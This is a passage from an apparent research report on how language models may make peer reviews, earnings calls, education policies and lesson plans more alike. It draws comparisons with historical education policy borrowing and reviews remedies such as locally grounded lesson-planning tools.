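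Irons also tests whether models are responsible for the change in language by comparing managers' prepared remarks with their answers to questions. After the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in the remarks but not in the answers. If managers had simply picked up new business vocabulary, it should have appeared in both. However, the remarks could still differ as much as before from one company to another, since neither study of earnings calls reports whether they have become more alike.

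### Peer reviews

Peer review is a good place to look for convergence because researchers can compare what several people wrote about the same paper. Journals and conferences ask several experts to review each paper partly because different readers notice different problems. If the reviewers all use similar models, an editor might learn no more from three reviews than from one.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, did this for eight sources of reviews, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. A model listed the problems that each review raised, then identified which of them were the same. Gusev defined the overlap between two reviews, A and B, as:

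overlap = (problems in both A and B) / (problems in whichever review raised fewer)

If one review raises five problems and another raises eight, and only one problem appears in both, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in late 2026. The table shows the change for a typical paper.

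| ICLR | Problems per review | Different problems in three reviews | New problems in the third review | Problems shared by two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 0.49 |
| 2023 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.49 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 19.4 | 6.1 | 0.42 |
| 2025 | 7.2 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 0.45 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 0.61 |
| 2027 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 5.5 | 1.10 |

The 2026 and 2027 figures come from reviews that were still under discussion, and the earlier ones from final versions, so only the last two rows give a fair comparison across that break. Still, the number of shared problems was slightly lower in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, so reviewers did not start to repeat each other more as soon as ChatGPT came out. Someone who looked only at the data through 2025 might have concluded that models had no effect.

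Gusev also used a detector to flag reviews that a model had probably written or edited. Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Across five sources of journal reviews, the gap was 5.4 points. These comparisons are between reviews of the same paper, so the gap can't be due to flagged reviews covering papers with more obvious flaws.

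When a model rewrote human reviews without changing their points, the measured overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so a shared style can't explain most of the gap. To check for detection errors, Gusev also ran the detector on ICLR reviews for 2020–2023 and treated the 45% with the highest scores as if a model had written them. These reviews didn't overlap meaningfully more than the others, so the detector doesn't seem to be picking out reviewers who always made conventional criticisms.

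But unflagged reviews at ICLR became more alike too. Their overlap rose from 10.8% to 14.5% in one year, which would account for 3.7 points of the total 9.3-point rise. Some of these reviewers may have used models in ways the detector missed, for example by asking for a list of weaknesses and writing it up themselves. The papers could also have changed. If more authors wrote with models, more papers might share the same obvious faults, which careful human reviewers would all point out.

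### Do reviewers judge by different standards?

Reviews can become more alike without any change in what reviewers value. Abdulhai and colleagues tested more directly whether human and model-written reviews value different things, using about 9,000 papers from ICLR 2026, each with one review classified as human and one as model-written. They used another model to record which strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. Human reviews were 32% more likely than model-written ones to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise its clarity and 32% more likely to discuss the relevance of the research. Model-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method would work on a larger scale).

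These criteria are institutional values in a fairly strict sense, because they help determine what counts as good research. If editors follow the reviews, authors have a reason to spend more time on reproducibility and less on explaining their work clearly. Some scientists would welcome the added attention to reproducibility, but few would want authors to put less effort into clarity. Gusev cites other signs of a shift. LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR mention originality less often, and in a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms that concern a paper's appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Models take more than half of their criticisms from appendices, which reviewers at some conferences don't have to read.

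In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the others, although the abstract reports a difference of a full point. Models give much higher scores when they review papers entirely on their own. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three models gave ICLR papers average scores of 6.8 to 7.9, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The scientists who submitted model-written reviews therefore probably chose the scores themselves or lowered the ones the models suggested, and they seem to have kept more control over the scores than over the reasons for them.

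Reviewers who let a model write for them may also be busier, know less about the topic or care less about clarity than those who don't. Only random assignment can rule out such differences, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried a form of it in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers took papers whose authors would accept either of two policies and randomly moved 10% of them to a complete ban on LLMs. The other papers stayed under a policy that let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

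The policies made almost no difference to the outcome. The average score was 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser policy, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer.

The result is harder to interpret because many reviewers ignored the rules, so both groups used models, though to different degrees. In a separate part of the trial that randomly assigned reviewers to a policy, a detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. The trial suggests that allowing help with reading and polishing doesn't change which papers a conference accepts. It didn't test what happens when a model writes the whole review, or measure whether reviews became more alike or used different criteria.

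### How to test policies and judgments

Policies and court judgments are harder to study than peer reviews. A ministry may write an appraisal policy only once in ten years, and there are too few ministries for a useful experiment. School districts would be a better choice. If a new law required every district in 40 regions to write an appraisal policy within a year, researchers could give districts in 20 randomly chosen regions an AI assistant and ask the others to write without one.

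Researchers should assign whole regions rather than single districts because neighbours copy each other. If a district without the assistant borrowed its neighbour's policy, it would pick up the model's defaults anyway, and the experiment would miss part of the effect. The ICML trial also shows that some people will use a model even after agreeing not to, so researchers would need records of who used what instead of guessing from the finished text.

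Wiles and Horton's hidden drafts would be worth copying. The model would also write a policy for each district in the comparison group, but nobody there would see it. Researchers would then know which of those districts' choices match the model's defaults by coincidence. For example, they could count the districts that give teachers individual targets without any suggestion from a model.

Readers who don't know which districts had the assistant would record each policy's assumptions, and researchers would compare the effective number of schemes in each group with the number in the districts' old policies. Suppose that number falls from 6 to 4 in districts with the assistant and from 6 to 5 in the others. The new law and ordinary copying would account for a fall of about 1, and the assistant for another 1. A third group that used a consultant's template would show whether policies written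 with the assistant are more alike than those written with the help districts would otherwise have bought.

Courts offer another way to study this, because some assign cases to judges at random. If a court introduced a drafting assistant for some judges before others, researchers could compare judgments in similar cases before and after each group gained access. They would have to record the judges' reasons as well as who won, because outcomes might differ less than reasons, just as scores in the ICLR reviews differed much less than criteria did.

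## What did borrowed policies do to the education systems that adopted them?

Governments had been adopting one another's education policies for about two hundred years before generative AI could draft them, and researchers have studied how some of those policies worked in classrooms. Policy borrowing, as researchers call it, has often changed documents, timetables and examinations much more than it has changed teaching.

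### Why governments cite other countries

The simplest reason to borrow a policy is that it seems to have solved a problem elsewhere. *Transnational Education Transfer Overtime* (Eta, 2021) traces this view to Victor Cousin, who reported on Prussian schools in the hope of improving French ones. Cousin wanted reformers to study the problem at home, find a school system that had dealt with a similar problem, and recommend its solution.

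Governments also cite foreign examples to win arguments. The comparative education scholar Jürgen Schriewer, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, called this externalization. In this theory, education systems normally justify themselves by their own traditions and values, and turn to foreign examples when those no longer settle a dispute. Steiner-Khamsi, in *Policy-Borrowing and Lending in Comparative and International Education*, describes noticing this while anti-racist education policies were spreading across Europe. Policymakers mentioned other countries when they had to justify a controversial reform, and insisted that they had borrowed a policy even when their version barely resembled the original. Steiner-Khamsi (2004), in *The Global Politics of Educational Borrowing and Lending*, adds that governments are more likely to borrow when smaller reforms have failed and the argument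 at home is deadlocked.

Norway's education ministry was selective about the sources it cited for its 2006 school reform. Five expert commissions cited 469 texts in their reports, but the ministry cited only 22 of those texts in its two papers explaining the reform. Twenty of the 22 were in a single commission's report, which relied heavily on recommendations from the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests. Steiner-Khamsi concludes that the ministry preferred the OECD's authority to that of its own experts. A ministry can follow advice without citing the same texts, so the count doesn't show how much of the commissions' advice it ignored.

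Some governments have little choice about borrowing a policy, because a lender or donor makes money conditional on it. Others borrow without saying so, or without noticing, which Eta calls "silent" borrowing. A policy's origin also gets harder to identify as the policy spreads. At least 48 countries adopted university quality assurance policies between 1983 and 2010. The first countries to copy a policy usually name the country they copied, while later ones can say they are following international standards. By then, Steiner-Khamsi writes, the policy is "everyone's and nobody's reform", and analysts sometimes have to look for a local problem that fits the solution their government has already chosen.

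### What happens to a policy on the way

David Phillips and Kimberly Ochs, who studied English interest in German education, divided borrowing into four stages, which Eta summarises:

1. Attraction: something at home, such as a poor result on an international test, makes a government look abroad.
2. Decision: the government commits itself to a change. It may have seen the policy work, or it may want a "quick fix" and not check whether its schools have what the policy needs. It may also make a "phoney" decision, which appeals to voters but which it never means to carry out.
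3. Implementation: officials and teachers adapt the policy, support it, delay it or refuse it.
4. Internalisation: the policy becomes part of the local system, and the government evaluates it, which may start the search again.

People reinterpret a borrowed policy at every stage. An official visiting a foreign school understands it through schools at home, a minister stresses the parts that suit the government, and head teachers adapt the policy to their own purposes. Suppose one of the two ministries admired a country where teachers discuss each other's lessons over coffee. If its own schools were used to inspectors, teachers there might end up treating the discussions as another inspection.

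Critics object that real policymaking is much less orderly than the model, and that the model may not fit poorer countries, where the first push often comes from outside. The distinction between a quick fix and a phoney decision is still useful, because only a government that chooses a quick fix wants classrooms to change, even though both can leave them as they were.

The English educationist Michael Sadler warned in 1900 against wandering among the world's school systems "like a child strolling through a garden", picking flowers and leaves and expecting them to grow at home. He thought that what happens outside schools matters even more than what happens inside them, so a reformer who copies only the schools misses most of what made them work.

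### The same policies or the same words?

Researchers disagree about the overall effect of this borrowing. The sociologists John Meyer and Francisco Ramirez, who developed world-culture theory, argue that governments adopt mass schooling, standard subjects and other reforms partly because these have become signs of a proper modern state. A poor agricultural country and a rich industrial one may therefore write similar curricula even though their needs differ. This is a worldwide version of the pressure to become alike that DiMaggio and Powell described in organisations.

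Official documents give the theory some support. A 1991 study by Meyer, Aaron Benavot and others compared official primary-school curricula from 1920 to 1986 and found that very different countries gave time to much the same subjects. Actual schools have also become more alike in some ways. Schools in most places group children by age and put one teacher in each classroom (Steiner-Khamsi, 2025, *Time in Education Policy Transfer*). People aged 15 and over had completed an average of 3.7 years of school in 1960 and 6.3 in 2000 (Steiner-Khamsi, 2025, *Learning from elsewhere*). A shared belief that every child should go to school probably contributed to this rise, though so did economic growth and parents' demands.

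Other figures are weaker evidence of convergence. *Time in Education Policy Transfer* reproduces a count of 6,700 education reforms in 147 countries between 1961 and 2017, but the count doesn't show whether the reforms grew more alike. The number of countries and territories taking the PISA tests rose from 43 in 2000 to 80 in 2018, but school systems that take the same test can still teach differently.

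Steiner-Khamsi belongs to the other camp, which studies how each country translates a reform. Test-based accountability or public–private partnership means something different in each place, even though school systems seem from a distance to be adopting the same policies. In the 2004 book, she suggested that what policy analysts say may have converged more than the reforms themselves.

World-culture theorists explain this gap as loose coupling, meaning that an organisation's documents may be only weakly linked to what its members do. A school that adopts the structures outsiders expect keeps their money and approval, and it can avoid disruption by letting teachers carry on as before. Under a new appraisal policy, for example, a head teacher might look into each classroom for five minutes and then complete the full observation form. The ministry would have a record for every teacher even though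 the teachers had noticed little change.

The two camps therefore agree on many of the facts. World-culture theorists see local differences as mostly noise around a global pattern, while translation researchers think a policy consists of those differences. The evidence for convergence is strongest for things a ministry can set by law or pay for, such as years of schooling and lists of subjects. It is much weaker for what teachers and students do together, where most of the problems in the cases below occurred.

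### Outcomes-based education in South Africa

South Africa's first democratic government began introducing outcomes-based education in 1998 through a programme called Curriculum 2005, drawing on ideas from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere. The curriculum described what students should be able to do at the end of their studies and left teachers to work out much of the content and method. This approach appealed to reformers who wanted to replace the apartheid syllabus, because it promised that every student could succeed and gave teachers freedom they had not had under the old system.

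Teachers who design their own lessons need training, books and time. The apartheid government had denied much of this to schools for Black children, so the reform was hardest to carry out in the schools it was most meant to help. A government review in 2000 found that teachers struggled with the curriculum's complicated language and had too little training and too few materials. The government simplified the curriculum, and about a decade later it returned to specifying content in detail.

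*A Systematic Review of the Implementation of Learner-Centred Pedagogy* (Sakata, Bremner and Cameron) draws on eight studies of South African schools, where the new curriculum also called for learner-centred teaching. Some describe classrooms without enough desks, laboratories or science equipment, teachers who lacked general teaching skills, and students who thought they learned more from traditional lessons. Others found motivated teachers and hard-working classes, and better results where schools had libraries and computers. These studies suggest that the policy mainly reached classrooms that already had what it required.

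### Learner-centred teaching in Ghana

Donors have promoted learner-centred teaching in Ghana since the 1990s, through programmes involving the World Bank, Britain, the United States and UNICEF. In *Exploring postcolonial relationships within policy transfer*, Sakata, Yates and colleagues (2023) studied a more recent teacher-education project that foreigners paid for but Ghanaians led. They interviewed nine foreign development workers and nine Ghanaian officials and project staff.

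The project didn't set out to promote any particular way of teaching. One senior foreign consultant had once insisted on activity-based learning, but no longer minded which method teachers used as long as children learned. The Ghanaian leaders themselves made learner-centred teaching part of the reform. They told the researchers that they had consulted universities, teachers and the private sector, and that the result suited Ghana.

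When they explained the idea, however, they mentioned Montessori, Dewey and Vygotsky. Three of the group had doctorates from Europe and two had studied in North America. One remembered a North American class in which children sorted their household rubbish, drew a bar chart of it and presented the results, and wondered why Ghanaian students couldn't do the same. Sakata and colleagues had hoped to find a mixture of Ghanaian and Western teaching ideas, as in the universities that Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, set up after studying in the United States, but they found little sign of one.

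The choice was still Ghanaian, since people can have good reasons for preferring something they learned abroad. But the case shows that a ministry can adopt a foreign assumption without foreign pressure. The interviews can't show what then happened in lessons, and Sakata and colleagues suggest that a more Ghanaian version might still emerge in classrooms.

### What the reviews found in classrooms

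A systematic review by Sakata and colleagues covers 94 articles, published between 2001 and 2020, on learner-centred reform in 38 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 71 articles that reported how far classrooms had changed, 34 described teaching that was still mostly teacher-centred, 24 described a mixture, and 13 described mostly learner-centred teaching. None of the four purely quantitative studies among the 71 found mostly learner-centred classrooms.

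These are tallies of articles, so a study of three schools counts as much as one of three hundred. The reviewers also had to judge which group each article belonged in. Their grouping may miss partial change, since a class that is mostly teacher-centred after a reform may have been entirely so before it. Still, the result agrees with two earlier reviews. Michele Schweisfurth found many problems and few successes in 72 articles from one journal, and Gerard Guthrie found no successes in 1,112 publications on 142 countries. Guthrie's result is probably too bleak, because he has long defended formal teaching and personally decided which studies to include, and Sakata and colleagues did find some successes.

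The table shows how many of the 94 articles mentioned each of five common obstacles.

| Obstacle | Articles |
|---|---|
| Too few books and other materials | 42 |
| Teachers' beliefs about good teaching | 41 |
| Poor buildings or furniture | 25 |
| Teachers' lack of skill or experience | 23 |
| Students' reluctance or unfamiliarity | 16 |

In 14 of the studies, teachers worried that the new methods would harm students' learning, especially their preparation for exams. Teachers in Turkey argued that students need solid knowledge before they can think critically, much as supporters of direct instruction argue elsewhere. When exams reward recall, teachers who ignore the policy may be serving their students well.

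Textbooks and teachers' guides sometimes contradicted the policy. Botswana's textbooks didn't encourage the higher-order thinking that the reform called for. In Vietnam, the activities in textbooks were learner-centred, but the teachers' guides led only to superficial changes. Teacher education can also help or hinder a reform, depending partly on how long the training lasts and how much support follows, according to the 59 studies reviewed in *Teacher education as an enabler or constraint of learner-centred pedagogy implementation* (Bremner, Sakata and Cameron, 2023).

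It is also unclear how much students lost when a reform failed to reach them. *The outcomes of learner-centred pedagogy* (Bremner, Sakata and Cameron, 2022) reviews 62 articles that reported results of any kind from this way of teaching. Fifty-seven reported something positive, such as more motivated students or better relationships with teachers. Only nine measured students' progress objectively, while 26 relied on people's opinions of it. No article reported an objective lack of progress, which could mean that the methods work or that researchers rarely publish disappointing results.

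### England's whole-class lessons

Borrowed teaching methods also failed in England, a rich country where a shortage of desks can't be the explanation. In the 1990s, English students did worse in international mathematics tests than students in Taiwan, Korea and other Asian systems. Elliott's *Lessons from abroad* describes a report for the school inspectorate that singled out interactive whole-class teaching, in which the teacher leads everyone through a problem with a series of questions. The chief inspector wanted this method to fill half of primary lesson time, and 60% in mathematics. Schools rarely kept the imported methods for long.

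Elliott thinks the reformers copied a visible part of a much larger system. Students in the successful Asian systems worked harder in and out of school, and their parents expected them to. Many Japanese students attended private tutoring schools, which may have left their ordinary teachers free to spend lessons on interesting problems. English reformers saw whole-class teaching as a strength, but some Korean commentators considered the lack of individual attention in their classrooms a weakness.

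This argument rests on comparison, since nobody tested whether whole-class teaching would have worked in England with more homework or private tuition. But it shows how easily observers can pick the wrong practice to copy, even when they have visited the classrooms.

### Hong Kong's more careful borrowing

In the 1990s, Hong Kong introduced a Target Oriented Curriculum that used models from Australia, New Zealand and Scotland, but the curriculum failed. *Referencing and borrowing from other systems* (Forestier, Adamson and colleagues, 2016) reports that principals and teachers saw little use for it in a system where competitive examinations came first.

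For the larger reforms that began in 2000, officials started with the aims of education, consulted teachers, parents and employers, and took about ten years. Forestier and colleagues, who studied policy documents and interviewed 23 people, describe three ways in which Hong Kong used other systems:

- Officials looked widely for ideas and altered what they took. The new school-leaving diploma resembles the International Baccalaureate, but it has vocational options for less academic students and a grading scale for a wider range of ability.
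- They compared the new curriculum and examinations with foreign ones, so that universities abroad would recognise the diploma. They also used international tests to monitor progress.
- They hired foreign experts to help schools and officials carry out the reforms, after Hong Kong had chosen their general direction.

The principals considered school review the most successful import. Hong Kong took the combination of self-evaluation and outside review from Scotland, and put principals from other schools on the review panels. It had also studied English inspection and decided not to copy the practice of publishing reports on individual schools or using them to force out a school's leaders. The system drew public protests in its early years, but principals came to see it as generally fair.

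Hong Kong's reforms clearly changed who stayed in school. The old system had places for about a third of students in the last two years of secondary education, while about 86% of those who entered the new system completed it. Hong Kong rose from 14th to first in an international reading test between 2001 and 2011, but this rise is weaker evidence for the reforms because Hong Kong already did very well in international tests and many other things changed over the decade.

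Classrooms were harder to change. After complaints about workload, officials scaled back plans for teachers to assess students' work as part of the diploma. One principal asked of the new curriculum, "do we have the substance or spirit yet?" and said schools were returning to academic subjects because of university admissions. Foreign benchmarks required a minimum number of hours for each subject, which left less room for the broader curriculum the reformers wanted.

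Many of the people interviewed had planned the reforms or advised on them, so they may have judged the process kindly. Even so, Hong Kong is a more favourable case than South Africa or England. It had money, experienced officials and ten years, and it could reject the parts it didn't want.

Careful adaptation didn't protect every part of Hong Kong's reform from politics. Yan and Morris's *The life and death of liberal studies* explains that Liberal Studies, a compulsory subject meant to develop critical thinking, began in 2009 and drew partly on overseas models. After the 2019 protests, pro-Beijing politicians claimed that education had helped cause them. Hong Kong Free Press's *Hong Kong liberal studies to be renamed and reformed* (2020) reported that the government would halve the subject's hours, add more about mainland China and cut back on current affairs. A different subject, Citizenship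 and Social Development, replaced it in 2021.

### Is a model's draft a borrowed policy?

Nobody in these studies wrote a policy with a language model, so they can be compared with the two ministries' drafts only by analogy. The analogy is strongest where a draft offers a general recipe. Yearly observations, a four-level rubric and individual targets could go into almost any country's appraisal policy, just as learner-centred teaching went into dozens of curricula. Neither recipe includes what a particular country needs to make it work, such as head teachers with time to observe lessons.

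A minister who cites Finland or the OECD suggests that somebody has already tested the policy. An AI-written draft may gain similar trust because its prose is confident and professional. In the opinion article *Rethinking evidence-informed policy and practice in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Cong-Lem (2025) warns that an AI-written policy memo can resemble evidence without having traceable sources. Unlike the minister's citation, which is meant to persuade other people, a polished draft may mainly persuade the official who asked for it.

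A policy is easier to check and to challenge when its source is named. When Hong Kong adapted Scottish school review, it could ask Scottish inspectors how the system worked and what had gone wrong. Opponents could also look up Scotland and argue that Hong Kong was different. An official who finds individual targets in a model's draft has no named country to consult. The model may offer examples if asked, but they may not be the reason it suggested targets, and some may not exist.

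Silent borrowing makes this contrast less sharp. Ghana's reformers had absorbed many of their ideas as students, and a consultant's template may not list its sources either. But the Ghanaian leaders knew they were proposing a change and could defend it, whereas a default may get into a policy without anyone having proposed it.

The other large difference is how often borrowing happens. Until recently, learning from abroad took at least a visit or some reading. Steiner-Khamsi describes a shift from travelling observers to online platforms full of recommended practices, which policymakers in many parts of the world seldom use. A model can put the same kind of advice straight into a draft without an official having to look for it. A ministry rarely reforms teacher appraisal, but its schools produce lesson plans, reports and feedback every day. A model's assumptions could recur whenever someone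 uses the assistant, long after officials would have moved on from one borrowed reform to another.

### Will practice follow the text?

These differences lead to two opposite predictions, and nobody has tested either. The first is that loose coupling will protect schools from model-drafted policies as it did from borrowed ones. A better-written policy doesn't provide desks or make classes smaller. If university entrance still depends on exams that reward recall, teachers will still prepare students for them. The two ministries might then have almost identical policies while their schools differ as much as before.

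Models could even make documents a less reliable guide to what schools do. Paperwork once took schools some effort, so a completed report was at least weak evidence that something had happened. If a head teacher can use a model to turn three hurried notes into a full observation report in the policy's vocabulary, the ministry will learn less from it. An inspector who uses a model to summarise hundreds of such reports may wrongly conclude that the policy is working very well.

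The second prediction is that models will tie classroom practice more closely to policy, because they can write the documents that link the two. Borrowed reforms often failed partly because textbooks, teachers' guides and examinations still followed older ideas. A ministry could now ask a model for a policy, a rubric for observing lessons, lesson plans that would score well on the rubric, and feedback for teachers who scored badly. Many reformers would welcome this, and ready-made lessons might help where teachers lack materials or experience. But if the two ministries used the same assistant, their classrooms could become more alike too, and teachers would have less room to correct a policy that didn't suit their students.

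This second prediction assumes that the documents a model writes are consistent with one another, but they may not be. The model that Autenrieth tested favoured learner-centred principles, while chatbots in other studies wrote mostly teacher-led lesson plans. If that pattern holds, policies in many countries could converge on discovery and discussion while lessons converge on explanation and exercises, leaving policy and practice no closer to each other.

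Past borrowing suggests that the effects will differ from one part of a policy to another. Schools can easily follow a rule when compliance can be counted, so both ministries will probably get their yearly observations and their four levels. Whether a teacher can admit to a problem during an observation depends on trust and on what happened to the last teacher who did. In the country that has always used inspectors, teachers may treat the new observer as another inspector, even if the visit has a different name.

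Researchers could test both predictions by extending the experiment with school districts. Observers who didn't know which districts had used an assistant would visit classrooms before the policy and again two or three years later. The researchers would need to know which teachers planned lessons with a model. If lessons changed only among those teachers, the daily drafts would matter more than the policy. The observers should write their own notes, since a model's summaries might make the lessons sound more alike than they were.

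## What makes drafts depend less on a model's defaults?

An official who doesn't want a model's defaults to determine whether teachers have targets can specify this by adding a sentence to the request. A ministry can also pay for a model trained on its own country's documents. Several other remedies fall between these two, and the more expensive ones are not always better tested. Most of the evidence comes from lesson plans and short creative texts, so it applies to policies only by analogy.

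### Changing the request

A sampling method meant to increase variety had left most answers alike, so Jiang and colleagues doubted that users could do much about sameness and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues thought one failed method was too little evidence for this. They took "Write a metaphor about time" and 11 similar requests, reworded each in five ways, and tried them on their 15 models. One rewording asked for a "creative" metaphor, another told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and a third told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

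Variety rose sharply when measured with embeddings. Under the poet instruction, the number of independent directions in which the answers spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. These answers were the shortest, so length can't explain the increase. Counting ideas gave weaker evidence of greater variety. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify 39–45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, up from 20%, so the count is uncertain.

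Rewording the prompt therefore seems to make a model's most common answer less frequent without reliably adding many new ones. A ministry also needs an appraisal policy that suits its schools, rather than a surprising one, so it has to tell the model about them. Adding this kind of context has had uneven results. Describing a company changed strategic advice only modestly, while providing a definition of student agency changed lesson plans a good deal.

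Users may also leave out details that seem too obvious to mention, and a tool can prompt them for these. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (2025) describes an assistant for Ghanaian teacher education that offers drop-down lists, numbered choices and blanks to fill in. A related tool, the Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner, prompts users for the local language, local practices and curriculum details before it writes.

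Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues (2025) tested the planner in *Human Experts’ Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education*. Four specialists who knew Ghanaian schools each chose a standard national lesson plan and used the planner to generate another on the same topic. The national computing plan taught the principles of data security in English and in general terms. The planner's version mixed English with Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, and used mobile-money PINs, school reports and hospital records as examples.

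The specialists then scored the planner's lessons on 25 criteria. (The paper gives the top score as 3, but some scores are 4.) The average score was highest, at 3.6, for leaving teachers free to adapt the plan, and lowest, at 2.25, for representing Ghana's different cultures. The mathematics lesson scored only 1.2 for representing those cultures. One specialist wrote that most of the translations were inaccurate, and another wrote that some learners would not understand the local language.

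These scores come from people who judged plans they had generated themselves. They compared the national plans with the planner's in writing but didn't score the national ones, and nobody taught the lessons. A form also covers only what its designer thought of. If it collects the district, the class size and the language, the model's defaults may still determine whether the teacher or the students do most of the explaining.

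### Supplying the institution's own documents

Earlier documents contain many choices that nobody would think to list on a form. *AI Predicting Lesson Plans* (Bialik, Jackson and Dietiker, 2026) tested how much a model could learn from the earlier work of two high-school mathematics teachers near Boston. The teacher the paper calls Ms. Templeton usually explains new ideas herself, while Ms. Schneider prefers students to work them out. Each had planned four lessons on systems of equations, using a different textbook for each.

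The researchers gave ChatGPT-o3 three of the textbook lessons, the teacher's plans for them and the transcript of an interview about how she teaches. They then had it predict her plan for the fourth textbook. They did this twice for each teacher, once with a textbook that explains new ideas and once with one that has students discover them.

All four predictions matched roughly the same sequence of activities as the teacher's actual plan. They also followed the teacher's approach when the textbook took the opposite one. For example, when given the discovery textbook, the model correctly predicted that Ms. Templeton would not have students find any new ideas for themselves.

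Yet every predicted lesson was more student-driven than the teacher's own. When Ms. Templeton used the textbook that suited her, students' own work on familiar material made up 40% of her plan and 62.5% of the model's. The model also added an exit ticket, a short task at the end of class, to three of the four lessons. Plain requests to GPT-4 had produced mostly teacher-led plans, so the influence that remains after a model reads someone's documents may push drafts in a different direction from its default. The difference could also come from the newer model, or from the researchers' instructions, which described teachers as active users of textbooks.

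The study is only a promising demonstration because it involved just two teachers. Each lesson seems to have had fewer than ten activities, so one extra exercise could change the percentages a lot. Bialik and colleagues also didn't run the same requests without the teachers' documents, which would have shown how much the documents helped. In one case, the model departed from the teacher's approach and may have improved on it by teaching new material she had missed. Ms. Templeton hadn't noticed that the textbook's discovery lesson was meant to introduce something new, so she had treated it as revision.

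The ministry that has always used inspectors could probably supply years of reports and guidance. The other ministry, whose head teachers write little down, could record some of them explaining how they judge a colleague's teaching, much as the researchers used an interview. In both cases, the draft is likely to repeat old mistakes along with local knowledge.

### Asking for options or using several models

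An official can also ask for several policies and choose between them. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about time, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that gave a list. Asking for a list can therefore bring up ideas that a single draft would rarely contain. But it doesn't remove the default, since models asked for 20 varied mathematics problems still favoured computation.

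It probably helps to tell the model what should vary. If an official asks for three different appraisal policies, all three might include targets and differ mainly in their headings. The official could instead ask for one policy with individual targets, one with targets for the whole school and one with none.

Using a second model costs little more, but it won't help where models share a habit, such as comparing time to a river. The rewordings didn't help much with this either, because they varied each model's own answers more reliably than they increased the differences between models. When two models' drafts differ, the official at least learns that there is a choice to make, but agreement may only mean that the models learned the same habit.

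### Writing the first draft by hand

The best evidence for writing first is indirect. In the British experiment on political opinions, giving a model a full paragraph reduced the distortion much more than giving it bullet points. An official who can't write a whole policy might therefore write the disputed parts in full, with reasons, and leave the routine sections to the model.

Some school authorities in the Indian state of Karnataka require teachers to write lesson plans by hand. According to *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025), the authorities believe that writing makes teachers think about the content instead of passing on plans they found online. The rule is older than chatbots, and it no longer ensures that the ideas start with the teacher, because teachers with an AI planner can use its plans as a reference while writing by hand. Drafting without the planner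 also takes longer. Teachers had typically spent 45 to 90 minutes preparing a plan for the authorities, and most needed less than 15 with the planner.

### Building a tool for one school system

Shiksha Copilot, the planner in Karnataka, combines several of these remedies. It draws on the state's textbooks and follows the state's required 5E lesson format (engage, explore, explain, elaborate, evaluate). GPT-4o drafted the plans, and 23 curators trained in the subjects checked them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools had access to the plans and could adapt them.

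The curators changed only 4.1% of the 7,744 sections they reviewed in the English plans, and most of those changes were to formatting. They did much more work on the learning objectives, which the model used as the basis for each plan. The objectives for a lesson on the reflection of light, for example, covered basic definitions but left out how images form and the types of mirror. They found that a plan usually needed little editing once they had improved its objectives. Similarly, a ministry might get more from arguing about the aims of appraisal before anyone requests a draft than from correcting the draft afterwards.

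Review also depended heavily on the reviewer. Some curators changed nothing, while one changed about a sixth of the sections. Each plan had only one curator, who could miss a default that another would have questioned.

Teachers edited just 1.5% of their plans on the platform, but in interviews, experienced teachers described changing the plans in their heads and adding ideas from colleagues and training sessions. Newer teachers followed the text more closely. One teacher with 18 years' experience said that teachers submit the same plans every year "just for records" and teach much more than they write down. Teachers could depart from the model's text partly because their lessons were only loosely tied to the written plans.

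Teachers and their mentors also reported a move towards activities. A social science teacher who used to lecture for most of the lesson now had an activity for each topic. The designers had chosen activities that need no equipment, so treasure hunts and matching exercises kept recurring. Dennison and colleagues relied on interviews, surveys and usage records, and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much lessons changed or whether the tool caused the change. Teachers also said staff shortages and paperwork limited what they could do. At one school, three teachers were covering seven classes.

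A programme in Pakistan seems to have given teachers less freedom. In 2024, the education ministry and the company Taleemabad introduced AI-generated lesson plans in 341 public schools with 4,044 teachers. According to EdTech Hub, a research organisation that evaluated the plans, teachers had previously relied almost entirely on the textbook. They consistently rated the new plans as better than their own, yet many used them rarely or irregularly. Newer teachers valued the step-by-step support, while experienced ones found the scripts restrictive. Many teachers adapted or dropped plans that clashed with exam timetables or didn't suit their classes.

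A tool fitted to a country's curriculum can still use teaching methods from abroad. The Pakistani plans followed international models, including one in which the teacher gradually hands responsibility to the students. An American science-education group developed the 5E format in the 1980s. Both tools could protect schools from a model's default while passing on an assumption about teaching that their government had borrowed earlier.

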